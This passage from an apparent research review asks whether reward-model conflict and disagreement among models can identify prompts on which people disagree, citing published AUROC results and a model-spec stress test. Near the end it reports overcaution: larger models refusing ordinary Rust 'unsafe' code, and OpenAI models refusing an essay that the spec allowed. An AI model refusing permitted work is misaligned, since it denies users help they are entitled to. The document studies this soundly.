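Precision also depends on how common hard cases are. In the example, the top 100 includes 40% of the hard cases and 6.7% of the other prompts. If only 1% of real requests were hard cases, a cutoff with the same rates would flag 70 requests in every 1,000, and four of those would be hard. The AUROC would still be 0.67, but precision would fall from 40% to about 6%. A researcher who adds extra borderline prompts to the test set therefore has to recalculate precision for real traffic.

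### How noisy labels limit the correlation

Even a perfect signal can't correlate perfectly with noisy labels. Let $T$ be the disagreement that an unlimited number of raters would show on each prompt, and $H$ the disagreement that the actual panel shows. If the panel's errors are unrelated to the conflict score $X$, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(X, H) = \mathrm{corr}(X, T)\,\sqrt{R}$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the human labels, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between prompts. With a reliability of 0.6, a perfect signal would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77. A measured correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.52. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and only approximate for rank correlations.) Noise in the conflict score lowers the ceiling further. If the score's own reliability is 0.5, the highest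 correlation to expect is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5}$, or about 0.55.

The ceiling on the correlation between measured conflict and human disagreement should be calculated from the split-half reliability of the disagreement scores, not from the agreement between individual raters. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.55 for a set of borderline safety prompts, after reducing a four-point harm scale to two categories, but the square root of that figure is not the ceiling because it measures agreement between raters.

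### Reward scores on contested pairs

The closest published test concerns ordinary reward models with one overall score. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used individual annotators' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether these scores distinguish pairs of responses that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree on. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

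Most of this disagreement was not about harm. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 one. Only 4–5% involved a choice between complying and refusing, as when a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Another 20% of the MultiPref sample, but none of the HelpSteer2 one, involved a choice between two refusals.

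Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. They compared these models with distributional models, which predict a range of scores for each response. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences.

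| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single score** | | |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on every annotator's label | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | – |
| **Distribution of scores** | | |
| Normal distribution, earlier training method | 0.55 | 0.57 |
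| Normal distribution, new training method | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Probabilities for ratings of 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The models with a single score did no better than chance. Strongly contested pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, so each test set probably had only 55–75 of them. That gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, so most of the results below 0.5 are compatible with chance, while the best distributional results are clearly above it. But even an AUROC of 0.65 is slightly lower than that of the conflict score in the worked example.

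This counts somewhat against treating a near-tie in the overall score as a sign of a hard case. Two responses will have close overall scores if one leads on helpfulness and the other leads equally on harmlessness, but also if they are alike. Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness could distinguish these situations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The model predicted how likely annotators were to give each response both the lowest and the highest rating, and the researchers averaged this likelihood over the responses of five leading language models. They then read the 50 highest-ranked prompts. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and in another eight the request was unclear.

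There were 21 such prompts in 50, compared with 4–5% in the samples of contested pairs, though the datasets differ. Zhang and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for these prompts, so we don't know how many would divide people. By definition, some models refused them and others didn't, so a refusal classifier would probably have found the same 21, which is why the protocol needs one as a baseline.

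### Later reward models

Several later methods also try to represent disagreement, but none of the published results shows that they can reliably identify hard cases. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adapts DPO to allow for a preference label being correct, reversed or really a tie. It gives the tie option the most weight when the policy's implicit preference between the responses is close to its recent average.

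Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on UltraFeedback to MultiPref without further training. The average tie weight was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on pairs that divided the annotators, and 0.100 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. With more than 10,000 pairs, these differences are statistically significant but small. Cho and colleagues don't report an AUROC for human disagreement, but in another test, where the tie weight averaged 0.094 on artificial ties and 0.084 on normal pairs, the AUROC was 0.62. The tie weight was highest on the pairs that most annotators called a tie, so it seems to respond more to indifference than to opposition.

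Votes alone can't fully separate the two. Suppose that people's scores for each response follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share who prefer the first response is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

A 60:40 vote between two responses could come from people with mild preferences or from people with strong and opposite ones. A gap of 0.25 between the responses' mean scores with a combined spread of 1 describes the first group, while a gap of 1 with a combined spread of 4 describes the second, and both fit the vote equally well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

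Fang and colleagues' solution is to add two labels to each response, recording whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. This raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 73% to 78–82% for a model trained on MultiPref. But the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, and the main tests measured accuracy and calibration. The results therefore don't show that the learned spread is larger on prompts that divide people.

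A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a reward model that draws many possible scores for each response from a distribution of any shape. In a comparison with repeated human annotations, the distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. This makes the model better suited to detecting hard cases, but a researcher would still have to compare it with the baselines.

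*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lets several reward models vote on each pair of responses. A small group of them matched the human vote shares better than any single model that always picks a winner. That baseline is easy to beat because, on a 70:30 vote, a model that can only pick a winner is off by at least 30 percentage points, while one Bradley–Terry model could in principle predict 70% exactly.

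### Disagreement between trained models

The largest related test is *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, in which Zhang, Sleight and colleagues compared models with each other instead of with people. Each of the more than 300,000 requests set two values against each other, and the twelve models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automated step then gave each model $i$ a score $r_i^v$ for each value $v$. The disagreement score is the larger of the two standard deviations:

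$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \ldots, r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A request reaches this threshold if, for example, six models score 6 on one of the values and the other six score 3.

They then took 1,000 requests from each of three groups and checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec. An answer failed if at least two of the three AI judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

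| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When the OpenAI models disagreed, it was 4.6 times as likely that all five would fail. This is good evidence that disagreement helps to find requests for which the policy gives no clear answer. But as in the worked example, a list can be several times better than chance and still be imprecise. At least one OpenAI model gave a passing answer to about 95% of the high-disagreement requests.

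The result also depends heavily on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. If one judge's objection were enough to count an answer as a failure, the share of the highest-disagreement requests that all five models failed would rise from 9.7% to 49.4%.

AI judges are also poor substitutes for a panel of people. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge declared a winner on 74% of MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and on 73% of pairs with a clear human preference. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five broad values in October 2026, so the stress test's failure rates describe an older version.

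Disagreement between models can come from faulty training rather than a difficult choice. For example, one user asked for code that used "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust. Some of the larger models refused while smaller ones helped, even though anyone who knows Rust would find this an easy case.

Models can also agree on how to handle a request when people might well disagree. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Model Spec at the time told models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that the refusals broke this rule.

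The same thing happens with image classifiers. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared classifiers with people who had labelled the same images. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and several models sometimes all predicted the same label for an image on which people disagreed.

### Easy prompts with high scores

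Requests that almost everyone would refuse, such as one for help whittling a knife to kill someone, are likely to be the most common false alarms. Ranking requests by the size of the conflict would put these near the top, so the ranking could do worse than chance at finding hard cases.

Tanwar and Atanasova's XSTest results show how common such false alarms could be. The accuracies imply that their helpfulness and harmlessness models disagreed on at least 87% of the requests that should be refused and at least 85% of those that should be answered. XSTest contains few hard cases, if any, because it is clear which prompts should be refused, yet a sign test with these models would flag most of the set.

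Better reward models should have less of this problem. To measure it, the researcher can include prompts with obvious answers in the test set and report how many of them each measurement ranks in its top 100.

Ranking prompts by how evenly the two objectives are balanced might work better than ranking them by the size of the conflict. A prompt's threshold is the weight on helpfulness at which people are indifferent between a full answer and a refusal. The hardest prompts should be those whose threshold is close to the weight people typically use. Prompt B, the request for a home address, would rank low because few people are likely to put enough weight on helpfulness to give out the address. This ranking requires putting both rewards on a common scale and estimating the typical weight from separate human labels. It would fail on prompts where people refuse to trade one objective for the other.

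### Contested prompts with low scores

People can also disagree about a prompt when the helpfulness and harmlessness models both score the same response higher. One reason is that reward models learn average preferences. Suppose that 60% of people find the first response more helpful and 60% find it safer. Both models will score it higher, so they don't conflict. But if the 40% who find the second response more helpful and the 40% who find it safer are different people, 80% think it is better on one of the two objectives, and many of them may prefer it overall.

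A dispute can also be about something that neither score measures well. Annotators who disagree over two refusals may be reacting to how judgmental each one sounds, and both reward models may still give the same refusal the higher score. Disagreement over the request to use slang and emojis to retell a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust is partly about who may decide how a family's history is told, which isn't obviously a question of helpfulness or harm.

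The reward models may also agree because they share an error, which an ensemble wouldn't reveal, or because the sampled responses leave out the one that people would argue about. To distinguish these causes, the researcher can have people rate the same responses to the missed contested prompts, scoring helpfulness and harm separately. If most people's ratings show a conflict that the reward models' scores don't, the scores are wrong. If the ratings show no conflict but people still disagree about which response is best, more accurate reward models wouldn't flag the prompt either.
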